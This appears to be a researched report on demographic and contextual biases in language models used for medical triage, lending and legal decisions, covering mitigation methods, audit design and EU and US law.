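Models differ in how closely they follow a stated cost ratio. The GPT and DeepSeek models followed it closely over most of the range when they reasoned before answering, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without much reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded, even to extreme ratios. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction, but by less than the ratio required. Giving the models the probability threshold instead of the cost ratio produced similar results.

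A hospital can apply the decision threshold outside the model instead of relying on the model's response. Clinicians review a sample of local cases and decide how to weigh false positives against false negatives. Software then finds the probability cut-off that would have minimised the weighted total of errors on those cases and applies it to the model's estimates for new patients. This can work even when the probabilities are consistently too high or too low, as long as they rank patients correctly. The hospital has to pay for the clinicians' time and repeat the process when its model or patients change.

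Stating the costs corrects a badly placed threshold but does not by itself remove the effect of a cue. In the earlier example, where the cost ratio was 5, a patient at 20% was not referred to hospital because a cue lowered the estimate by 5 percentage points. At a ratio of 10, the threshold drops to about 9% and that patient is referred with or without the cue, but a patient whose estimate falls from 12% to 7% now misses a referral because of it. Researchers could check whether this happens in practice using the probabilities and decisions published by Yamin and colleagues, whose cases varied the patient's race and sex and included anchors.

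### Editing internal representations

A language model computes lists of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. These activations can encode a person's race or sex even when the person's file only implies it. Someone with access to the activations can find the part that encodes the trait and neutralise it without retraining the model.

Karvonen and Marks did this for race and sex in four steps:

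1. They ran a model on synthetic cases that signalled one group or the other and averaged the activations for each group at every layer.
2. They subtracted one average from the other. After scaling each number by how much it normally varies, the difference gives a direction along which the model separates the groups.
3. They found the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. While the model read a real résumé, they moved every token's activations to the midpoint.

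For a single trait, the edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original list of numbers, u is the direction (of length 1), v·u is the position of v along u, and b is the midpoint. If one group averages 4 along the direction and the other averages 2, the edit moves every token to 3 and leaves the rest of its representation unchanged.

In four open models, the edit reduced hiring gaps of up to 11 percentage points to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all of them. The directions came from synthetic cases but also worked on real résumés and reduced the bias caused by college names. Where the models had shown little bias before the edit, it changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points.

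The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Setting the direction to zero, a cruder edit, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. MMLU does not measure whether a model still picks the best candidates, so an employer would need to check that separately.

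Cook and Kazinnik applied a related method to loans. They compared the model's activations for sentences such as "A Black man with good credit applied for a loan" and the same sentence about a white man. From many such pairs they extracted the main pattern of difference, called a "control vector", and added or subtracted some of it as the model set an interest rate. The table shows the average size of the interest rate gap between paired applicants, in basis points, when the prompt contained full financial details.

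| Model | Race stated, before | Race stated, after | University only, before | University only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 23.5 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 17.4 |
| Command R+ | 17.6 | 12.0 | 12.2 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4 | 9.5 | 16.2 | 7.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.0 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Across all tests, the edit cut the gap by about a third on average and by about 70% at best, but it never eliminated the differences. In one test with a simpler prompt, Mistral's average gap shrank, but more pairs of applicants received different rates.

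These results probably overstate what a lender would achieve, because Cook and Kazinnik chose the strength of each edit to minimise the gap on the same applications they used to measure it. They also edited only one group's files at a time. A lender that copied this would have to know each applicant's race and process files differently because of it, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on disparate treatment. In a simple test with Mistral, the edit closed the gap by moving white applicants' rates to the level of Black applicants' rates, which were higher at low credit scores. Cook and Kazinnik state in the abstract that the method does not impair overall performance, but they report no test of accuracy.

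Karvonen and Marks's version avoids treating groups differently because it applies the same operation to everyone. It is also the better tested of the two, though only for hiring. Nguyen and Tan's results are a reason for caution about using such edits in new settings. When they averaged out race in Gemma 2B, its disparity score for university admissions fell by 58%, and the same edit also worked for hiring. But when they presented the same applicant details as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edit made Gemma reject almost everyone. Nguyen and Tan edited one layer of a very small model, while Karvonen and Marks edited every layer of larger ones, which may explain the difference in results.

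Only the developer, or someone who can run the model on their own computers, can make these edits, so a bank that uses GPT or Claude over the internet cannot. In medicine, neutralising the effect of sex throughout a model might also remove information that a diagnosis depends on.

### Further training

Developers can also train a model to ignore a cue. In consistency training, the model first processes a question without the cue, and developers then train it to respond the same way when the cue is present. Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used two versions of this method to make Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to irrelevant cues. One version matches the words of the model's answers with and without the cue, and the other matches its internal activations.

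The best evidence on whether such training carries over to other cues is discouraging. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four training methods on two small models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The training used multiple-choice questions that began with a suggestion such as "I believe the answer is B".

All four methods made the models less likely to follow this suggestion when it was wrong. In Gemma, two of the methods removed at least three-quarters of its effect and the other two removed about half. The methods helped less with five other kinds of cue, such as a planted earlier answer or a distracting fact. When the suggestion came at the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of its effect in either model.

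Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. If this holds for medical chatbots, training a model to ignore a friend who says "it's nothing serious" could also make it ignore one who rightly urges the patient to call an ambulance. Training on anchors in a patient's first message also might not help with an anchor that comes last.

The training did not remove the mechanism behind the effect, either. Gupta and colleagues had identified a few attention heads, components that move information between tokens, through which cues affected the answer. Resetting these heads after training corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by cues. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, likewise found that a model can treat mortgage applicants of different races equally and still carry an internal signal of race that could change its decisions.

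A method from Meta tries to teach models when race or gender is relevant to an answer. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that standard reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn high scores from a reward model, improved answers overall but widened the differences in answer quality between demographic groups. They then built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer.

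When a person's demographic group should not affect the answer, the training compares the answers to two prompts about people from different groups. For example, if one prompt concerns a woman and the other a man, software rewrites the answers about the man to refer to a woman, and the reward model scores both sets as answers to the woman's prompt. Training penalises the square of the difference between the two average scores, then does the same with the man's prompt. Using the same prompt for both sets matters because the reward model itself scored identical answers higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person.

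Demir and colleagues report that this reduced the differences without lowering overall quality, and that the models still adapted their answers where race or gender was relevant. This approach is more promising for medicine than training a model to ignore a trait everywhere. But people have to decide in advance when a trait is relevant, and the pairs do not cover tone, anchors or evidence order.

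Other attempts to carry training over to new tasks have had modest results. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, taught models techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice, such as imagining a person who contradicts a stereotype. Their methods cut bias by up to 14.8 percentage points on kinds of stereotype absent from the training examples. But most of the general improvement came from having the model revise its answer, and training alone had small and inconsistent effects. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), a debiasing tool trained on one set of programming tasks reduced the share of biased programs on new tasks, including housing and healthcare subsidies, from 60.0% to 54.4%. The difference, 18 programs out of 320, could easily be chance.

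### How the safeguards compare

| Safeguard | Who can apply it | What it can correct | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness instruction | Any operator | Easily recognised cues | One sentence | Other parts of the prompt can undo it |
| Removing the cue | Whoever prepares the file | Cues in separate fields | Lost information | Proxies remain |
| Combining several versions | Whoever prepares the file | Cues that software can swap cleanly | Extra runs and some human review | It misses cues nobody listed |
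| Stated cost ratio | Any operator | A badly placed threshold | Agreeing on priorities | The cue still moves the estimate |
| Internal editing | Whoever runs the model | Race and sex, so far | Some accuracy | It can break in a new format |
| Further training | The developer, or whoever can retrain the model | Cues in the training data | Data and computing | It carries over poorly and can suppress useful cues |

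No study has tested all six methods on the same medical, credit or legal cases, so their measured effects are not directly comparable. Removing the cue or combining versions is safest when the cue is in a separate field, such as a name or insurance type, because neither method depends on the model following an instruction. A hospital using a triage model should also state in the prompt how many false alarms it would accept to avoid missing one urgent case, since the model will otherwise apply a ratio that nobody chose. None of the six methods yet has good evidence for handling tone or dialect.

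## Audits, human review and legal duties

A lender that deletes a field or rewrites a prompt has to audit the model's outputs on its own applications to find out whether the change worked. Published studies cannot show this, because the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model, the prompt and the mix of cases. Some laws will soon require parts of such an audit.

### Designing an audit

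A lender that uses a language model for initial underwriting should write down, before running any tests, which details its rules allow the model to consider and whether each may count for or against an applicant.

The test cases should come from the lender's recent applications, with identifying details changed. A random sample shows how many ordinary decisions a cue changes, and a separate sample of borderline applications makes weak effects easier to find. The model should run with the full production prompt and settings, because added context can bring out a bias that a simple prompt does not, as Karvonen and Marks found in hiring.

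The lender can choose some cues in advance, such as names that suggest race or sex, faulty English and the order of documents. An automated search like the one by Arcuschin and colleagues can identify other candidates in the lender's own files. Because such a search tries many cues, the lender should confirm each finding on applications that the search did not use. It should also run some applications twice without changing them, to measure how often the model gives different answers to the same application.

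A human baseline shows whether the model is worse than the people it assists. Underwriters decide the same cases as the model, and each sees only one version of any application. If experienced underwriters' decisions differ between versions as often as the model's do, the rewritten versions may differ in something relevant to the decision. Matching the staff does not prove that a model is fair, since the staff may share its bias.

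The lender then needs a limit above which it will act. For a yes-or-no decision, the 95% confidence interval around a small net shift extends in each direction by about

1.96 × √(flip rate / number of pairs)

With a flip rate of 9%, 1,000 pairs give an interval of about ±1.9 percentage points, and 3,500 pairs give about ±1 point. Suppose a cue passes only if its whole interval lies within a 2-point limit. With 1,000 pairs, the measured shift must be almost exactly zero to pass, while with 3,500 it can be up to about 1 point. The limit only determines when the lender investigates. It does not make smaller shifts legal, because US credit law sets no tolerance for treating applicants differently by race.

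The lender should repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the format of the files changes. The contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice before replacing the model. Using a fixed set of cases makes the results comparable over time, and adding some new cases shows whether the results still apply to current applicants. Some differences the test flags will be due to chance, so the lender should check each one on new pairs before changing anything.

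### JustEva, a toolkit for legal decisions

*JustEva* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) turns the Chinese sentencing test by Hu and colleagues into an open-source toolkit that requires no programming. A user connects a model, and the software sends the model either the existing case facts or the user's own. It then reports inconsistency, bias and imbalanced inaccuracy, as the original study did.

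With 65 labels to test, some will look significant by chance. The toolkit therefore counts the significant results and calculates how likely such a count would be if no label had any effect:

P(at least k) = Σ C(N, l) τ^l (1 − τ)^(N − l), summed from l = k to N

N is the number of tests, k is the number of significant results, τ is the significance level, and C(N, l) is the number of ways to choose l tests out of N. At the 5% level, 65 tests would produce about three significant results by chance, and the probability of eight or more is under 2%. The three models in the demonstration had far more.

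| Model | Inconsistency | Labels with significant bias | Labels with unequal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 14.2% | 27 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 14.0% | 30 | 29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13.4% | 30 | 35 |

The formula treats the tests as independent, but they share a model and many of the same documents, so the true probability of a high count is larger than the formula gives. This hardly matters for a count of 27, but it could matter in a close case. The count also doesn't measure the size of the effects. A court should worry more about one label that adds 10% to sentences than about ten labels that each add 1%.

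JustEva covers only part of the audit described above. It does not measure how often a model changes its answer when the case stays the same, and its human baseline is the sentence in the original judgment. Its labels describe people and proceedings, so a court would have to add its own cases to test evidence order or writing style. A court outside China would have to add its own cases whatever it wanted to test.

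### What developers' own reports cover

Developers publish reports on their models, often called system cards, but these contain little about high-stakes decisions in healthcare, finance and law. The 2025 system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both include results on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Many of these questions do not give enough information to tell which of two people did something, so the correct answer is that it cannot be determined.

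A good score on a bias benchmark shows that a model avoids open stereotyping in short passages, but the benchmark does not measure approval rates, referrals or sentences. A model could decline to guess which of two strangers is a thief and still shift loan approvals by several percentage points. A hospital or bank should therefore ask its supplier for net shifts in decisions, with confidence intervals, on a task like its own.

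### What a human reviewer can and cannot catch

Suppose again that a model approves 60% of loan applications, but only 56% of the same applications when a cue changes. Of every 100 applicants with the unfavourable cue, the model refuses 44, and it would have approved at least four of those without the cue. A reviewer who reads all 44 files will probably find a plausible reason for each refusal, because borderline applicants have real weaknesses. Approved applicants have similar weaknesses, but the reviewer does not see their files.

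Even careful review of individual files does not reliably reveal bias, because the evidence comes from comparing files. A reviewer may still notice a very large shift, such as when a model recommends calling the police for nearly every Muslim man.

An institution can detect more bias by having reviewers decide a sample of cases before they see the model's recommendation, with the suspected cue hidden. Deciding first also protects reviewers against automation bias. To learn whether reviewers respond to the cue too, the institution can plant two versions of a case that differ in the cue in the review queue, several weeks apart. It should also record which people the reviewers overrule the model for, since review can widen a gap between groups as well as narrow it.

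### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness and systems for "emergency healthcare patient triage", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They also include systems that help judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Providers will have to look for and correct biases that could harm people's health, affect their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Public authorities and lenders that use credit-scoring systems must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, according to a commentary on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

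These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for credit, triage and judicial systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The EU said it postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside assessment under EU safety law, including many medical devices.

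A system already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly. A lender that launches a system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years. Much will depend on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change, since a new model can alter the size or direction of a bias. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

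The same regulation lets institutions use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias in any AI system, but only when synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must delete the data afterwards. This permission matters most for comparing real outcomes between groups, because testing with counterfactual pairs doesn't require knowing any real person's ethnicity. The regulation does not require users of high-risk systems to run such tests, nor does it generally require them for other AI systems.

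The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, explain how the high-risk class applies to general-purpose models. If a provider presents a model as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat it as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. A bank that repurposes a general chatbot to assess credit could take on the duties of a provider. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

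The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classes software as high-risk if it decides who gets limited hours of home care first. But it exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, because the official must review the relevant information in the reports. In Rickman's test on London care records, Gemma described women's needs less fully than men's in summaries of this kind, so the exemption is safe only if officials do read the original reports.

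Until the high-risk duties begin, applicants in the EU depend on older equality and data protection law. In a 2023 case about conventional credit scoring by the German agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if lenders rely on it heavily.

### US credit law after April 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans US lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion, age and several other traits. Disparate treatment remains illegal, and the official commentary on the Act's main regulation has long treated conscious intent as unnecessary. This weakens the defense that nobody intended a lender's model to charge more because an application said "Black". A counterfactual pair test is good evidence of disparate treatment.

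On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule took effect on 21 July. According to the accounting firm KPMG (2026), the CFPB reasons that a ban on discrimination "on the basis of" a trait does not refer to the effects of an action. The CFPB adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

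Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA. The rule does not change other laws. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and some states have similar laws.

A lender that refuses an application must be able to give the applicant specific reasons. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied this duty to complex algorithms and told lenders not to use one if it left them unable to give accurate reasons. The agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but the duty remains because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

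The duty to give applicants reasons for a decision helps them correct errors, but it is a weak check on bias because a stated reason can be true and still omit the cue that changed the decision.

### A lending case and a hospital case

State authorities have continued to act on automated lending. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest also allegedly failed to test its models for such effects and gave inaccurate reasons in refusal notices.

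Earnest's model was a conventional scoring algorithm, not a language model, but Cook and Kazinnik found that language models can also respond to an applicant's college.

In September 2024, Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies over generative AI software that summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. The state's attorney general alleged that the company had misled hospitals about the software's accuracy. The case concerned how often the summaries contained errors, but not whether errors were more common for some patients than others.

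### Arguments over group-outcome tests

A group-outcome test compares the results of real decisions between groups, such as loan approval rates for Black and white applicants. Under US law, a gap alone does not prove illegal discrimination. Where disparate-impact claims are available, the lender can defend a practice that serves a legitimate business need, and the other side can argue that a less harmful practice would serve that need equally well.

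Supporters argue that discrimination is otherwise too easy to hide. A lender can use a postcode or a college as a stand-in for race, and an applicant can't run a pair test without access to the model. Outcomes also reflect everything that happens after the model answers, such as reviewers overruling it more often for some people than for others. The consumer law organisation NCLC argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the new rule guts the CFPB's enforcement of fair lending.

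Opponents reply that groups differ in income, debt and credit history, so unequal approval rates are a poor sign of unequal treatment. In the Philadelphia Fed study of human lenders, adjusting for recorded risk removed most of the racial gap. A lender that fears a lawsuit could also adjust decisions by race until approval rates look equal across groups, which would itself be disparate treatment. And a statute that forbids treating people differently because of race arguably leaves it to legislators to decide whether lenders must also equalise results.

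The argument that approval rates can differ because the groups themselves differ is a strong objection to judging bias by raw approval rates. It is much weaker against the full legal test, which already lets a lender justify a practice that predicts repayment. That test is also harder to apply to a language model, because the lender often cannot identify which practice produced the gap. Whatever the law requires, a lender would therefore do well to use outcomes to detect possible bias and counterfactual pairs, which are applications that differ only in a protected trait, to find the cause.

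### Health care in the United States

The main US rule on bias in medical software comes from section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a regulation that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term broad enough to include a language model that helps a hospital with triage. As adopted, the regulation requires hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. These duties began in May 2025.

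The rule suits older tools, which had a field for race that a hospital could look up. A language model reads the whole record, so almost any use of one could involve the traits the rule covers. Those traits don't include homelessness or income, although both shifted recommendations in the Mount Sinai study. The rule applies to organisations that provide or insure care, so it probably doesn't cover a person who asks a chatbot at home whether to go to hospital.

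### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops the earlier version's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

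The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* mostly gives people rights to information. A lender must tell people that it uses automated technology in its decisions. If the technology materially influences a refusal, the lender has 30 days to describe the technology's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, as far as this is "commercially reasonable". Existing state law against discrimination still applies, and the developer and the lender can each be liable under it in proportion to their fault.

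The law defines human review more carefully than most laws do. The reviewer must have the training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. These requirements address the concern that reviewers will approve everything, but they do not help with patterns across many cases, because each review covers one person's case.

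Several of the shifts that researchers have found would escape the law:

- **Interest rates:** A worse price counts as an adverse outcome only if it is likely to limit, delay or effectively deny someone's access to the loan, or to alter that access fundamentally. The higher rates that GPT-4 Turbo set for Black applicants might not qualify.
- **Summaries:** The law excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for human review.
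- **Medical decisions:** Most of the law does not apply to health providers and insurers that federal privacy law covers. They must give patients a general notice that they use such technology, and more detail when it determines financial assistance.

Developers must tell their customers about a system's known limitations and about updates likely to affect its results. Notice of updates would help a lender decide when to repeat its audit. However, the duty to disclose known limitations gives developers little reason to look for bias, since a developer that never tests whether dialect affects the results has nothing to disclose about it.

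Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 a company usually gets 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement begins. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the state's lawyers would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. EPIC, a privacy organisation, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many likely users are exempt and that individuals cannot sue.

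### Courts

Guidance for judges in England and in the US federal courts is mostly about how much to delegate to a language model. The English guidance also warns that a model's answers reflect biases in its training data, and refers judges to their handbook on equal treatment. Neither gives judges a way to measure how far bias shifts a model's answers.

US federal judges are advised to check everything that AI produces. Checking works well for catching invented citations, but less well for catching bias in an accurate summary that puts the prosecution's evidence last, where it tends to carry more weight. A court could reduce this problem by asking for two summaries that present the sides in opposite orders.

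The EU will go further in December 2027, when its duties for high-risk systems start to apply to some judicial tools. The European Commission's draft examples include software that drafts judgments or suggests how precedents apply to the facts. They exclude software that searches the evidence or arranges events in a timeline, because the Commission considers that these tasks do not evaluate the material. A timeline is less arbitrary than an order chosen by one side, but a person or the software still has to select the events.

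### Shifts that fall between the rules

The table compares what the two main approaches to discrimination would catch. It assumes that US credit or health law defines the protected traits.

| Cause of the shift | Ban on disparate treatment | Group-outcome test |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race or sex | Covered | Detected if the gap is large enough |
| Dialect or faulty English | Covered only as a stand-in for a protected trait | Detected in part |
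| Frightened or uncertain tone | Not covered | Detected only if one group uses the tone more |
| Homelessness | Not covered | Detected only through its overlap with a protected group |
| Order of the evidence | Not covered | Missed if the order is unrelated to group |

An outcome test detects only part of a language bias. Suppose, for example, that faulty English lowers an applicant's chance of approval by 5 percentage points, about the size of the effect in Gemma 3 27B. If 40% of applicants in one group and 10% in another write this way, the bias creates a gap of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points between the groups. With approval rates near 60%, a lender would need about 17,000 applicants from each group for an 80% chance of detecting that gap, even if the groups were alike in every other way. The test would still not measure the harm to people in the second group who lost a loan because of their grammar.

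The clearest gap in legal protection concerns the order in which a model is given evidence. This order can change a decision about anyone without necessarily creating a difference between groups, so there is no reason for discrimination law to forbid this effect. A defendant might appeal, but would first have to know that the order had changed the decision.

The AI Act could cover more cases than discrimination law, because its duties are not limited to discrimination. If a model's output changes with a patient's tone, that could count as a bias that affects health, and the Act's requirements also address poor robustness and unpredictable behaviour. Whether the Act covers such cases will depend on how regulators and courts interpret its wording after December 2027, and on whether the system is classed as high-risk.
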